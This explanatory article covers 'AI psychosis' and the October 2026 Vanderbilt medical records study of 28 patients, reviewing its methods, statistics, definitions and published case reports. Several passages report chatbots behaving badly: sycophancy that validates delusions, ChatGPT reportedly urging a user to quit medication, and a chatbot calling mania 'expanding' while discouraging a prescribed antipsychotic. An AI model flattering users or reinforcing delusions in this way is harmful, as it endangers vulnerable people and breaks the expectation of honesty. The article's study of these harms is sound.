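# AI psychosis and first-episode patients: the Vanderbilt medical records study of October 2026

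## Psychosis, first episodes and chatbots: the background

"AI psychosis" is an informal name for psychosis in which a person's use of an AI chatbot seems to have brought on or worsened the symptoms. It is not an official diagnosis, and psychiatrists disagree about whether the name is a good one. The term spread in 2025, after newspapers and magazines described people who had lost touch with reality during long conversations with ChatGPT. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* on 7 October 2026, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues made one of the first attempts to count such cases in medical records. They classed 28 patients as having AI psychosis, out of 215,712 who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode.

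Most of the terms in that result are much older than chatbots.

### Psychosis and the illnesses behind it

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses contact with reality through delusions, hallucinations or disordered thought. A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. For example, a man may remain certain that a newsreader is sending him private messages even after his family have watched the same broadcast and noticed nothing. A hallucination is a perception with no outside source, such as a voice that criticises a woman when she is alone. Disordered thought mainly appears as speech that other people cannot follow.

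*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) quotes the American diagnostic manual DSM-5, which describes delusions as fixed beliefs that are "not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". So someone who picks up a strange theory online and drops it when a friend objects does not have a delusion. Clinicians sometimes struggle to distinguish a delusion from a strongly held idea, and a few sentences in a patient's notes may not be enough to tell which it is. Tong and colleagues also warn against confusing hallucinations such as hearing voices with chatbot "hallucinations", the engineers' term for false output.

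Psychosis is a set of symptoms that several illnesses can produce. Schizophrenia is the best known. It often combines delusions and hallucinations with social withdrawal, loss of motivation and trouble thinking clearly. Psychosis can also appear during mania, the phase of bipolar disorder in which mood and energy run abnormally high and the person hardly sleeps. Manic delusions are often grandiose, such as a belief that one has a mission to save the world. Severe depression, alcohol, other drugs, some prescription medicines and lack of sleep can also cause psychosis. Doctors usually diagnose schizophrenia only after excluding these other causes, so a patient who arrives at hospital with delusions for the first time may leave without a settled diagnosis.

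Estimates of how many people develop psychosis each year range from 15 to 100 per 100,000, according to *Understanding Psychosis*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health. A city of a million people would therefore have between 150 and 1,000 new cases a year, regardless of chatbot use.

### The first episode and the period before it

First-episode psychosis is the first time a person's psychotic symptoms reach a clinical level. It can occur at any age, but NIMH puts the usual onset between the late teens and the mid-20s. Stephan Taylor, a University of Michigan psychiatrist whom Gavin interviewed in *AI and psychosis*, says an episode often starts when a young person with an underlying vulnerability encounters a trigger, such as a strong drug, a breakup or a bereavement. He suspects that a chatbot that reinforces negative thoughts could be a new kind of trigger, though he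 had not yet treated such a patient.

People at the age when a first psychotic episode is most likely also often use generative AI. Gavin cites figures from the research organisation RAND showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use it for mental health advice, compared with 13% of everyone aged 12 to 21. Some young people will therefore, by coincidence, be confiding in a chatbot in the month their first episode begins, whatever its replies contain.

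Researchers define a "first episode" of psychosis in different ways. Among the studies covered in *Personality domains in early stages of psychosis*, one counted first psychiatric hospitalisations, one accepted anyone whose first episode fell within the past two years, and another required more than a week of active symptoms and no more than six months of earlier antipsychotic treatment. *Translating Evidence for Early Intervention in Psychosis (TRANSLATE)* gives a stricter convention of at most six weeks on antipsychotics.

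The Vanderbilt researchers counted a patient as first-episode if the treatment team documented the AI interaction during the patient's first psychiatric presentation for psychotic symptoms. This definition dates the episode by contact with doctors, but the symptoms may be much older. NIMH notes that people commonly have psychotic symptoms for more than a year before they receive treatment. A "first-episode" patient in the Vanderbilt records could therefore have been unwell for months before using a chatbot.

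A first episode of psychosis often follows a period of mild or brief psychotic symptoms, a state called clinical high risk. A student in this state might start to feel that strangers on the bus are exchanging glances about her, yet still be able to say that she is probably imagining it. Clinicians identify the state with structured interviews, and most of the people they identify do not develop psychosis in the next few years. *A Clinical Perspective on Multidimensional Assessment of Clinical High-Risk States for Psychosis* summarises a meta-analysis of 27 studies and 2,502 patients, which estimated that 18% had developed psychosis after six months, 22% after one year, 29% after two and 36% after three.

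Because of those numbers, psychiatrists stopped calling this stage the "prodrome", meaning the early phase of an illness. A stage is a prodrome only if the illness follows, as *Progression from being at-risk to psychosis* points out, so nobody can diagnose one in advance. Similarly, when a person at high risk becomes psychotic after weeks of talking to a chatbot, nobody can observe whether they would have become psychotic without it. In studies that predate ChatGPT, about a third of high-risk patients became psychotic within three years.

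Doctors want to treat a first episode of psychosis early because delay does harm. The gap between the start of psychosis and antipsychotic treatment is 62.5 weeks in high-income countries and 125 weeks in low- and middle-income countries, according to *TRANSLATE*. Untreated psychosis interrupts education and leads to job loss, and about one in ten people harm themselves during long periods without treatment. *Intervention Programmes for First-Episode Psychosis* describes a critical period of two to five years after symptoms begin, when treatment works best. Some people who get treatment early never have a second episode. The American standard of care is coordinated specialty care, in which one team provides medication, psychotherapy, family support and help with work or study.

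So it matters where a person looks for explanations during the untreated months. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in a first episode often type their odd perceptions into search engines. Chatbots can now take the place of search engines, and instead of a page of links they give an answer that the user can go on discussing with them all night.

### Why chatbots tend to agree

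A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage will continue. To reply, the program calculates which words or pieces of words are likely to come next in the conversation, adds one, and repeats until the reply is complete. This basic procedure does not separately check whether the reply is true, although newer products add web searches and longer reasoning. Prediction alone makes for a poor assistant, so companies also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare replies and the training shifts the model towards the kind they preferred. Because people often like to hear that they are right, this training can, without anyone intending it, produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Tong and colleagues trace sycophancy to the reward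 for agreeable, validating answers.

A chatbot's replies become more personal over time because each one depends on the earlier conversation. If a user has spent three weeks discussing a theory about hidden messages, new replies will build on that discussion. Some products also store details about the user, such as names, interests and past topics, and use them in new chats. *Characterizing the spiral*, a narrative review, identifies three features that recur in reported cases: replies that adopt the user's way of speaking, content tailored to the user, and sycophancy. It is still only a hypothesis that these features together drive delusions.

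The psychiatrist John Torous, interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), named conversations of thousands of messages as a real risk. He also named believing that the chatbot is sentient and, perhaps, using voice instead of text. He said these features often appear in public reports of harm, but their presence does not mean that harm will follow.

### From a hypothesis to the first cases

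After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, experimented with it and had what he calls a gut feeling that it could be risky for people prone to delusions. He raised the idea in an August 2023 editorial in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. According to *ChatGPT psychosis* (Dolan, 2025), he argued that using the chatbot feels like talking to a living being, even though the user knows that a machine is producing the words. He suggested that this mental conflict might feed psychosis in predisposed people, especially if the chatbot confirmed their far-fetched ideas.

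He had no verified cases, so he made up examples. In one, the patient believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot, and in another, that he and ChatGPT have devised a plan to save the planet from climate change. A patient could have the spying delusion about a telephone almost as easily, and people with psychosis have included the technology of their day in their delusions for over a century. The climate delusion is different because it needs something that answers. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a commentary from 2025, treats the phenomenon as a familiar illness in a modern form, but concedes that a program that replies makes the problem more serious.

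The hypothesis attracted little notice for almost two years. Then, between May and June 2025, monthly views of the editorial rose from about 100 to more than 1,300, as press reports multiplied and critics complained that an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, had made it too flattering. *The New York Times* reported on Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who asked ChatGPT about the theory that reality is a simulation. He came to spend up to 16 hours a day with the chatbot, which reportedly encouraged him to give up his medication and told him he could fly if he believed it completely. *Rolling Stone* described a man who came to see ChatGPT as a divine mentor. In August, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on a fatal case in which the chatbot appeared to confirm a 56-year-old's paranoid beliefs.

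These stories justified further investigation but established little else. The 56-year-old already had a history of mental illness. Torous cautions that press accounts may leave out medical context such as a family history of schizophrenia, and reporters tend to choose the most dramatic cases. Østergaard took a similar view in his follow-up editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025). In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he says he is quite certain that chatbots can cause delusions, but considers his opinion "quite uninteresting" until someone tests it. He asked for case reports by clinicians who had examined the patient, interviews with patients, and experiments on volunteers.

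The case reports came first. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, described new-onset psychosis in a 26-year-old chatbot user, probably the first such case in a peer-reviewed journal, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. In December 2025 Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine madness*, described a patient who also had substance-induced psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient who turned to a chatbot to make sense of a psychedelic experience. The chatbot's replies recast his symptoms as part of a spiritual awakening. The report includes the chat content, so readers can judge the replies for themselves. In both of these later cases, a drug could have produced psychosis without the chatbot.

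Other researchers tested the chatbots directly by writing messages a psychotic person might send and grading the replies. In one such test, which Psychiatric News covered in *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (March 2026), ChatGPT often responded inappropriately. In another, by Yeung and colleagues, simulated users expressed increasingly delusional thoughts, and the chatbots reinforced subtle delusions more readily than openly stated ones. Such experiments can compare chatbots, but they cannot measure whether anyone becomes ill because they involve no patients.

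Clinicians at Vanderbilt were seeing more incoming patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). They had little published research to draw on. Of the seven articles on AI psychosis in the scoping review of chatbot harms, six were conceptual and the seventh was the simulation by Yeung and colleagues. Østergaard's group had searched the psychiatric notes of the Central Denmark Region, as PsyPost's *AI and mental health* describes, and Bergson and colleagues knew of no other published analysis of how often the problem occurs. The Vanderbilt team needed the records of a whole medical centre because a single case cannot show how many other patients used a chatbot and came to no harm, or how those patients differ from the ones who got worse.

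## The Vanderbilt study: how the cases were found and what they showed

The Vanderbilt team searched notes that treatment teams had written during routine care, picked out patients whose notes mentioned AI, and judged from the wording what part a chatbot had played in each illness. They also posted a preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed, titled *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. The preprint's abstract, Psychiatric News and the press reports agree on the main numbers but differ on a few minor ones, and some of those differences look like copying errors.

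### From 578,058 encounters to 73 patients

The search covered everyone who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center since 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Psychiatric News gives 15 April 2026 as the closing date, while the preprint gives 1 April, but the preprint and the later reports list groups of the same size. Because the search included no records from before ChatGPT, the researchers could not check whether delusions about AI became more common once people could talk to one.

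In those 40 months the 215,712 patients had 578,058 encounters with the service, or between two and three each on average. An encounter is one recorded contact, such as an appointment or a hospital stay. The exact total comes from Lee (2026), *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a Korean blog article that credits it to Dolan (2026), *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*. The most detailed press account of the study, Лищук (2026), *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, written for the Russian science site N + 1, rounds it to "more than 578 thousand". It uses a word that normally means a hospital admission, but that cannot be right, because no single medical centre admits 14,000 psychiatric patients a month.

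According to the preprint, the researchers first searched for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI" and then discarded records that had nothing to do with artificial intelligence. They needed the second step because in medicine "AI" can also stand for aortic insufficiency, a leaking heart valve. 刘 (2026) describes the same combination of keyword search and manual screening in *与AI互动或加重初发精神病患者症状*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

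A keyword search can also miss relevant notes. A search for "ChatGPT" and "AI" would not find a patient whose doctor wrote only that he "talks to his computer all night", or one whose doctor never asked about chatbots.

The team next kept only records in which the primary diagnosis included psychosis. This step would exclude, for example, a woman who stopped sleeping during a month-long conversation with a chatbot and came to the clinic with severe anxiety, however strange the conversation had become.

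The study would also exclude most people at clinical high risk, since their symptoms have not yet reached the level of psychosis. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that there is evidence that generative AI could worsen psychosis in people who are at clinical high risk or in its early stages. The Vanderbilt records are relevant to the early stages, but evidence about people at high risk has to come mostly from other sources.

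By Лищук's count, 187 encounters involving 73 patients remained after both filters, or about one encounter in 3,100 and one patient in 3,000. The patients were between 17 and 81 years old, with a median age of 32, and 48 of them (65.8%) were men. Коммерсантъ's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary, calls 32 the average age. "Median" is probably correct because it is the more specific term, and the two measures can differ by several years when a few patients are much older than the rest.

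### Three raters and three groups

Three raters then read the notes of the 73 patients. They had to decide whether a patient was experiencing AI psychosis, and they sorted everyone into one of three groups:

- AI psychosis, 28 patients: the notes documented chatbot use, and the raters judged that it had worsened the psychotic symptoms.
- Neutral use, 17 patients: the notes documented chatbot use with no link to the symptoms. Лищук gives looking up recipes as an example.
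- AI-themed delusion, 28 patients: AI featured in the patient's delusions, but the notes contained no evidence that the patient had used a chatbot.

The 28 patients with AI-themed delusions are different people from the 28 with AI psychosis. The two groups are the same size by coincidence.

Suppose a man tells a psychiatrist that an artificial intelligence has chosen him for a mission. If the notes say that he has spent his nights discussing the mission with ChatGPT and has become more certain of it, he belongs in the AI psychosis group. If they record only the belief, he belongs in the AI-themed delusion group, even though he may have used a chatbot and not been asked about it. Which group a patient is placed in therefore depends partly on how thorough the original notes were.

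The raters also had only secondhand accounts of the chatbot use. A patient or relative told a clinician about it, the clinician wrote a sentence or two, and a rater interpreted them, perhaps years later. If a clinician wrote that a chatbot "validated" a patient's beliefs, a rater could not tell whether it agreed enthusiastically or merely failed to object.

The study compared the AI psychosis group with two other groups. The neutral users also had psychosis and used chatbots, so this comparison shows what distinguishes patients whose use seemed harmful from those whose use did not. The patients with AI-themed delusions had psychosis and were preoccupied with AI, so they help to separate the effect of talking to a chatbot from the popularity of AI as a subject for delusions.

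Neither group represents ordinary patients with psychosis, because all 73 had a note that mentioned AI, and most people whom Vanderbilt treated for psychosis presumably did not. The study therefore compares patients with AI psychosis to a small and unusual set of other patients. It cannot show how patients with AI psychosis differ from people with psychosis in general.

### How the team established a first episode

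Лищук explains that, to apply their definition of a first episode, the researchers traced each record back to when the patient first presented with psychotic symptoms and checked whether the notes from that point mentioned chatbot use.

This check depends on both how new the illness was to the doctors and when the notes first mentioned a chatbot. Suppose two hypothetical patients, both 22, are admitted with delusions for the first time in March. One tells the admitting doctor that ChatGPT has been helping him decode hidden messages, and the doctor writes it down, so he counts as first-episode. The other has had the same conversations but mentions them only at a follow-up appointment in July. Read literally, the rule excludes him, although many psychiatrists would say he is still in his first episode four months into treatment.

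The rule could also count a later episode as a first one. A patient who had an episode years ago in another state and does not mention it could look like a new case in Nashville. The raters would catch this only if someone had recorded the earlier treatment.

The rule needs adjusting for patients with AI-themed delusions, because by definition their notes contain no chatbot use. Applied literally, it would leave that group with no first-episode patients, but the team found several. The researchers presumably checked instead whether the delusion about AI was already present at the first presentation. If so, "first episode" means something slightly different in that group.

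### What set the 28 patients apart

Seventeen of the 28 patients with AI psychosis were in their first episode, according to Lee; the preprint gives the share as 60.7%. The share was 3 of 17 (17.6%) among the neutral users, according to Лищук, and 8 of 28 among the patients with AI-themed delusions. The Russian and Korean reports give this last share as 28.5%, but it rounds to 28.6%.

| Characteristic | AI psychosis (28 patients) | Comparison groups | Difference | Source |
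|---|---|---|---|---|
| First episode | 17 (60.7%) | Neutral use: 3 of 17 (17.6%) | p = 0.006 | Lee; Лищук |
| First episode | 17 (60.7%) | AI-themed delusion: 8 of 28 (28.6%) | p = 0.03 | Lee; Лищук |
| Age | Median 27.5 | Median of all 73 patients: 32 | AI psychosis group younger, p = 0.02 | Lee; Лищук |
| Men | 19 (67.9%) | Both groups together: 29 of 45 (64.4%) | Shares nearly equal | Лищук |
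| Diagnosis of unspecified psychosis | More common | Less common | p = 0.03 | Лищук |
| Past psychiatric admissions | – | – | Not significant | Лищук |
| Prescriptions for psychiatric drugs | – | – | Not significant | Лищук |
| Suicide attempts | – | – | Not significant | Лищук |
| ChatGPT as the matching keyword | 15 (53.6%) | – | – | Preprint |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the groups did not really differ. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small groups, gives 0.006 and 0.03 for the first-episode counts in the table. The printed p-values therefore fit the counts, despite mistakes elsewhere in the press reports.

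The first-episode comparison with the AI-themed delusion group is less secure than the one with neutral users. If the raters had judged one of the 17 patients not to be in a first episode, the p-value for the first comparison would have risen from 0.03 to about 0.06, above the usual threshold. The comparison with neutral users would have stayed below the threshold after two such changes, but not after three. A single change is plausible because a treatment team's choice of words can decide whether a patient counts as first-episode.

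The 60.7% is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 42% to 76%, so the true share could be less than half or more than three-quarters. The interval doesn't account for any bias in how patients entered the sample. These figures also don't measure the chance that a first-episode patient will develop AI psychosis.

The AI psychosis group was also younger and more often diagnosed with unspecified psychosis, the label doctors use when a patient clearly has psychotic symptoms but the underlying illness is uncertain. Both differences may largely reflect the group's many first-episode patients, who tend to be young and to have provisional diagnoses. To learn whether age matters by itself, the researchers would have to compare younger and older patients at the same stage of illness, and 28 cases are too few to do that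 well.

The team compared at least six characteristics. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely at least one will produce a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Three of the four p-values are 0.02 or 0.03, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. The fourth, 0.006 for first-episode patients against neutral users, is the strongest.

The proportion of men was similar in the AI psychosis group (67.9%) and among the other patients (64.4%, calculated from the total). Readers can infer little about chatbots from the male majority in the AI psychosis group, because most patients in the comparison groups were men too.

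The researchers found no significant difference between the AI psychosis group and the other patients in past psychiatric admissions or past prescriptions. This is a little odd, because if most of the AI psychosis group were presenting with psychosis for the first time, one would expect them to have fewer of both. Perhaps some of the first-episode patients had received earlier treatment for depression or another condition, or perhaps the groups were too small to reveal a real difference. Finding no significant difference in a study of this size does not mean that the groups were alike, and the same caution applies to the finding on suicide attempts.

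ChatGPT was the matching keyword for 15 of the 28 patients in the AI psychosis group (53.6%). Лищук reports this as the share who used ChatGPT, but in the preprint it is the share whose records were found with that search term. Some of the other 13 patients may also have used ChatGPT, because their notes could have referred to it only as "AI". The figure is also not evidence that ChatGPT is more dangerous than its competitors. That comparison would require knowing how many Vanderbilt patients used each chatbot, which cannot be determined from the notes.

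The dates are similarly limited as evidence. Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but chatbots in general had also become more popular by then.

### The chatbot's role in each case

For the AI psychosis group, the raters also recorded the role the chatbot appeared to have played. They chose from four categories that the team had fixed before reading the notes: catalyst, amplifier, co-author and object. According to Lee, the categories came from a scheme published in *The Lancet Digital Health* earlier in 2026. The Harvard Gazette names the scheme's creators as John Torous, the computer scientist Matthew Flathers, and Spencer Roux, who worked to bring in the patient's perspective.

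Because the researchers fixed the categories in advance, they could not invent one to suit the cases they found. But some patients may fit none of the categories, or two of them. If a man worships a chatbot as a god and its replies strengthen his belief, the chatbot is both the object of his delusion and an amplifier of it, but a single label would record only one of these roles.

The raters classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases, meaning that it worsened symptoms that were already present. It was the object of the delusion in six cases. It was a catalyst in only three, setting off symptoms in someone who had previously had none.

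That makes 27 patients, but the accounts differ on how the last one was classified. Лищук and Коммерсантъ put the patient in the co-author category, in which a chatbot builds a harmful story with its user. 刘 and Lee report no co-author cases and one patient who fitted none of the four categories.

The second version is somewhat more likely. 刘 states both that the co-author category was empty and that one patient remained unclassified, and a misprint is unlikely to have produced both statements. The Russian articles contain errors in the same list. Both give 63.4% for the 18 amplifier cases and 4.6% for the single co-author case, but the correct figures are 64.3% and 3.6%. The preprint also gives 64.3% for amplifiers. Коммерсантъ repeated both wrong percentages five days after Лищук published them, so the two articles are probably not independent sources.

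The shares recalculated from the counts are 64.3% amplifier, 21.4% object, 10.7% catalyst and 3.6% for the disputed patient. Reporting them to one decimal place overstates their precision, since each patient accounts for 3.6 percentage points.

Whichever version is right, co-author cases were at most one in 28. That is surprising at first, because the best-known press stories describe almost exactly this kind of case, with a user and a chatbot elaborating a theory together over hundreds of messages. The low count may partly reflect what doctors write down, since the raters read notes instead of conversations. To recognise a co-author, a rater has to see who introduced each idea and how the other party built on it. If a clinician's summary says that "ChatGPT agreed with his beliefs", the chatbot looks like an amplifier, even if the full transcript would show that it helped invent them.

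### The limits the researchers state

Psychiatric News reports two limitations. All the data came from one site, and the rating system has no clinical validation.

The study used records from a single institution, which limits how far its numbers apply elsewhere. Vanderbilt is a large academic medical centre in Nashville, and its patients may differ from those of a rural clinic or a hospital in another country. Some of its clinicians may also have asked about chatbots more often than psychiatrists elsewhere, because they had noticed the rise in AI-related delusions that prompted the study. The 28 cases are 0.013% of Vanderbilt's mental health patients, but another hospital with identical patients could find a different percentage if its clinicians asked different questions.

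The missing validation is the more serious problem, because every main result depends on the ratings. The raters decided who belonged to the AI psychosis group, so their decisions determined the 28, the 17 of 28 and the role counts. Using three raters can guard against one person's eccentric judgement, but three people can agree and still be wrong, particularly if they have all read the same incomplete note.

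The group is defined by chatbot use that "worsened" symptoms, but that word records an opinion, since the raters judged only what the notes described. The definition is therefore compatible with Sheffield's statement, reported by Lee, that the study cannot establish whether AI use causes psychosis or makes it worse.

To validate the ratings, researchers would need to check them against better information about the same patients. They could interview patients and relatives, use dated events to establish when the delusion began, and read the chat logs to see what the chatbot replied. If independent clinicians with all of this material usually agreed with raters who had only the notes, later studies could use the method at other hospitals with more confidence.

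## What counts as "AI psychosis"

Bergson and colleagues define AI psychosis in one short phrase, "psychosis-worsening chatbot use". In practice a patient had to meet three conditions:

1. The medical record contained a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder.
2. The notes documented that the patient had used a chatbot.
3. The raters judged that this use had made the psychosis worse.

The neutral users met every criterion except the raters' judgement of worsening. The patients with AI-themed delusions had no documented chatbot use for the raters to judge.

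A delusion about AI does not by itself count as AI psychosis, because a patient can have one without using a chatbot. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, a narrative review, describes patients who had the impression that social media platforms were reading their thoughts or selecting content to harass them. Recommendation algorithms, which choose what a user sees next, lend themselves to such beliefs because their choices can be personal enough to feel like surveillance. A patient who tells a psychiatrist that "the AI" is watching him may mean his video feed.

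The judgement about worsening leaves the most room for error. In the published version of the study, Bergson and Vassall sorted the patients and Sheffield settled their disagreements. The first two agreed on 86.1% of patients, a figure not corrected for chance agreement. The definition also sets no minimum for how much worse a patient had to become or how heavily they had to use the chatbot. Entirely new symptoms count as worsening too, since the 28 include three patients who seemed to have had none before.

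The diagnosis requirement is broad too. Eight of the 28 had unspecified psychosis, seven had schizophrenia, seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features and three had brief psychotic disorder. One each had psychotic depression, schizophreniform disorder (an illness like schizophrenia but shorter) and substance-induced psychosis. So a patient in this group has AI psychosis in addition to an ordinary diagnosis. The mix of diagnoses doesn't distinguish the group very clearly either. Eight of the 28 had unspecified psychosis, compared with none of the neutral users and half of the patients with AI-themed delusions.

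Other researchers define the term differently. In Caldwell and Ho's definition, the symptoms arise after chats with an AI and relate to AI. By that standard, a man whose chatbot agrees for weeks that his neighbours are poisoning his dog does not have AI psychosis, because his delusion is about the neighbours, though the Vanderbilt raters could have counted him. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) includes both the onset and the worsening of symptoms, but only in association with intensive or prolonged use. Two hospitals using different definitions could therefore report different counts of "AI psychosis" from identical patients.

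### Related problems that are not psychosis

In everyday use, people apply the term much more broadly than any of these definitions. Au Yeung and colleagues note that people use it for mania without psychotic symptoms and for intense emotional dependence on a chatbot. They warn that it could become internet slang for ordinary heavy use or for a program's mistakes.

Someone who depends emotionally on a chatbot may talk to it for hours every evening, feel miserable when the service is down and neglect her friends. This can harm her, and Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that it may have more in common with a behavioural addiction than with psychosis. But she knows she is talking to a chatbot and has no psychotic disorder, so the Vanderbilt study would not count her.

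The distinction gets harder when she believes that the chatbot loves her back. This is one of the three main themes in reported cases of AI psychosis, along with spiritual awakenings and the belief that the AI is conscious or godlike. The belief alone is weak evidence of illness. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a July 2026 YouGov survey in which roughly 10% to 20% of American adults said that AI systems are already conscious. The World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, ICD-11, excludes beliefs that are normal in a person's culture from its definition of delusions, and a belief this common is getting close to that. A clinician would have to look at how fixed her belief is, what else she believes and what she does about it. If she has stopped eating because she thinks the chatbot is testing her devotion, the case for a delusion is much stronger.

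Suicidal crises involving chatbots are also a separate problem, because people can be suicidal without being psychotic, or the reverse. Several press reports describe people who attempted suicide or died by it after a chatbot apparently encouraged them, and some of these cases are the subject of lawsuits. They may involve the same agreeable replies as AI psychosis. OpenAI estimates the two problems separately. In 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, about twice the share with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

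The boundary between AI psychosis and odd beliefs is the least clear. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, recount a Canadian news report about a 47-year-old man who became convinced that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory after ChatGPT repeatedly praised his ideas. Most amateur mathematicians who overrate their work are not psychotic, but this man kept his conviction even when outside evidence contradicted it, which suggests a delusion under the DSM-5 definition that Tong and colleagues use.

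In the Vanderbilt study, a patient could count only if the treating doctors had recorded a psychotic disorder. This excludes most people who merely have strange ideas, but it also misses anyone who was deluded and never saw a psychiatrist. Some researchers have proposed the term "LLM-associated psychological destabilisation" for the wider range of effects, from slight shifts in belief to severe illness. The term would be of little use for counting cases until someone decides how small a shift qualifies.

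### Three hard cases

Published case reports give far more detail than a few sentences in a progress note, so they are a good way to check which cases the Vanderbilt definition includes.

Caldwell and Ho describe a 41-year-old man who called the police from a hotel because he felt that "unseen forces" were targeting him over his freelance work with AI. He had been writing about AI "quantum research", using AI systems to answer questions, compile data and generate symbols, one of which reminded him of a symbol from his childhood. He had been working longer and longer hours and hardly sleeping. He also used cannabis and testosterone, according to his father, and laboratory tests supported this account. He had experienced substance-induced psychosis before. He declined admission and left the emergency department the next day.

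This man would probably qualify. His doctors wrote that AI use "likely exacerbated" his symptoms, and substance-induced psychosis is an acceptable diagnosis, since one of the 28 Vanderbilt patients had it. A strict rater might ask whether the "AI modalities" in the report included a chatbot, because the Vanderbilt team reserved the category for clear use of a conversational product. Caldwell and Ho suggest that he lost sleep by working long hours, which made him worse and led him to work more. They do not report that any program agreed with his delusions. The case is awkward because working all night on a novel might have had the same effect, and nobody would classify that as a separate kind of psychosis.

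In the second case, there is a record of the chatbot agreeing with the patient. Shah and Morrin's *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history. He had taken a large dose of psilocybin mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours in six nights. He believed his brain had been rewired and perfected and should be studied. His doctors diagnosed a substance-induced manic episode with psychotic features.

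He gave them the transcript of a long conversation with ChatGPT-4o. Some of the chatbot's advice was sensible, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. But when he asked what mania was, it told him that he was "expanding", and it called his visit to the emergency department a sign of strength. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. He refused the drug at first and cited the chatbot's advice as an influence.

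Shah and Morrin call the chatbot's contribution "speculative" and consider the drugs a more likely cause. The patient could still meet the Vanderbilt definition even if mushrooms started his psychosis, because the definition requires only that chatbot use made it worse. Shah and Morrin also write that the chatbot was one of several factors in his deterioration, and the patient said after recovering that technology had amplified his vulnerability. He would probably qualify, and his refusal of treatment is a reason to count him even if the chatbot's replies didn't strengthen any of his beliefs.

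A rater who saw only the sentence about speculation could easily decide otherwise. None of the three Vanderbilt groups is for unclear cases, so this rater would have to put him with the neutral users, a group that includes people who had asked ChatGPT for recipes.

In the last case, a 60-year-old man came to a Seattle hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon developed hallucinations, as Dolan (2025) reports in *His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT’s health advice*. He had bromism, a form of poisoning caused by too much bromide over a long period, which can produce paranoia and hallucinations. After consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide. He bought it online and used it for three months, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. His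 doctors published the case as *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Raters would probably have excluded him, and they should have, because the chemical made him ill and the same advice in a magazine would have done the same harm. But the definition's wording gives no grounds for excluding him. He had psychosis, he had used a chatbot, and his symptoms would probably not have appeared if he had never consulted it about salt. He also resembles a catalyst case.

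Requiring that the conversation itself acted on the patient's beliefs or symptoms would fix this. That condition would exclude the bromide case but still include the man with the mushrooms. It would also exclude Caldwell and Ho's patient if lost sleep was the only problem. Some psychiatrists would object to that, because a chatbot that is available all night may do much of its harm by keeping people awake. Researchers will have to decide whether the term covers that kind of harm, a decision currently left to each rater.

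### The dispute over the name

Hudon and Stip use "AI psychosis" only as a description and say they are not proposing a diagnosis or claiming a cause. They place it within the stress-vulnerability model, a 1970s theory that psychosis develops when stress becomes too much for someone already susceptible. In this view, a chatbot is a new kind of stress acting on a familiar illness. *Reports of ‘AI psychosis’ in patients are emerging* (Hudon, 2026) calls the term an "emerging shorthand", and the American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026) keeps it in quotation marks.

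Some researchers object to the word "psychosis" and prefer "AI-associated delusions", the term used in *Characterizing the spiral*, because delusions are usually the only prominent psychotic symptom in the reported cases. Au Yeung and colleagues compared these reports with the main symptoms of psychosis. Hallucinations seldom appear, and a few accounts connect them with lack of sleep. Disordered thought is not prominent, although some users write long, rambling texts with the chatbot. People with schizophrenia often lose interest in company, whereas these users tend to withdraw from other people while becoming intensely sociable with the chatbot. These users also willingly let the chatbot make their decisions, whereas patients with psychosis may feel that an outside force controls their actions.

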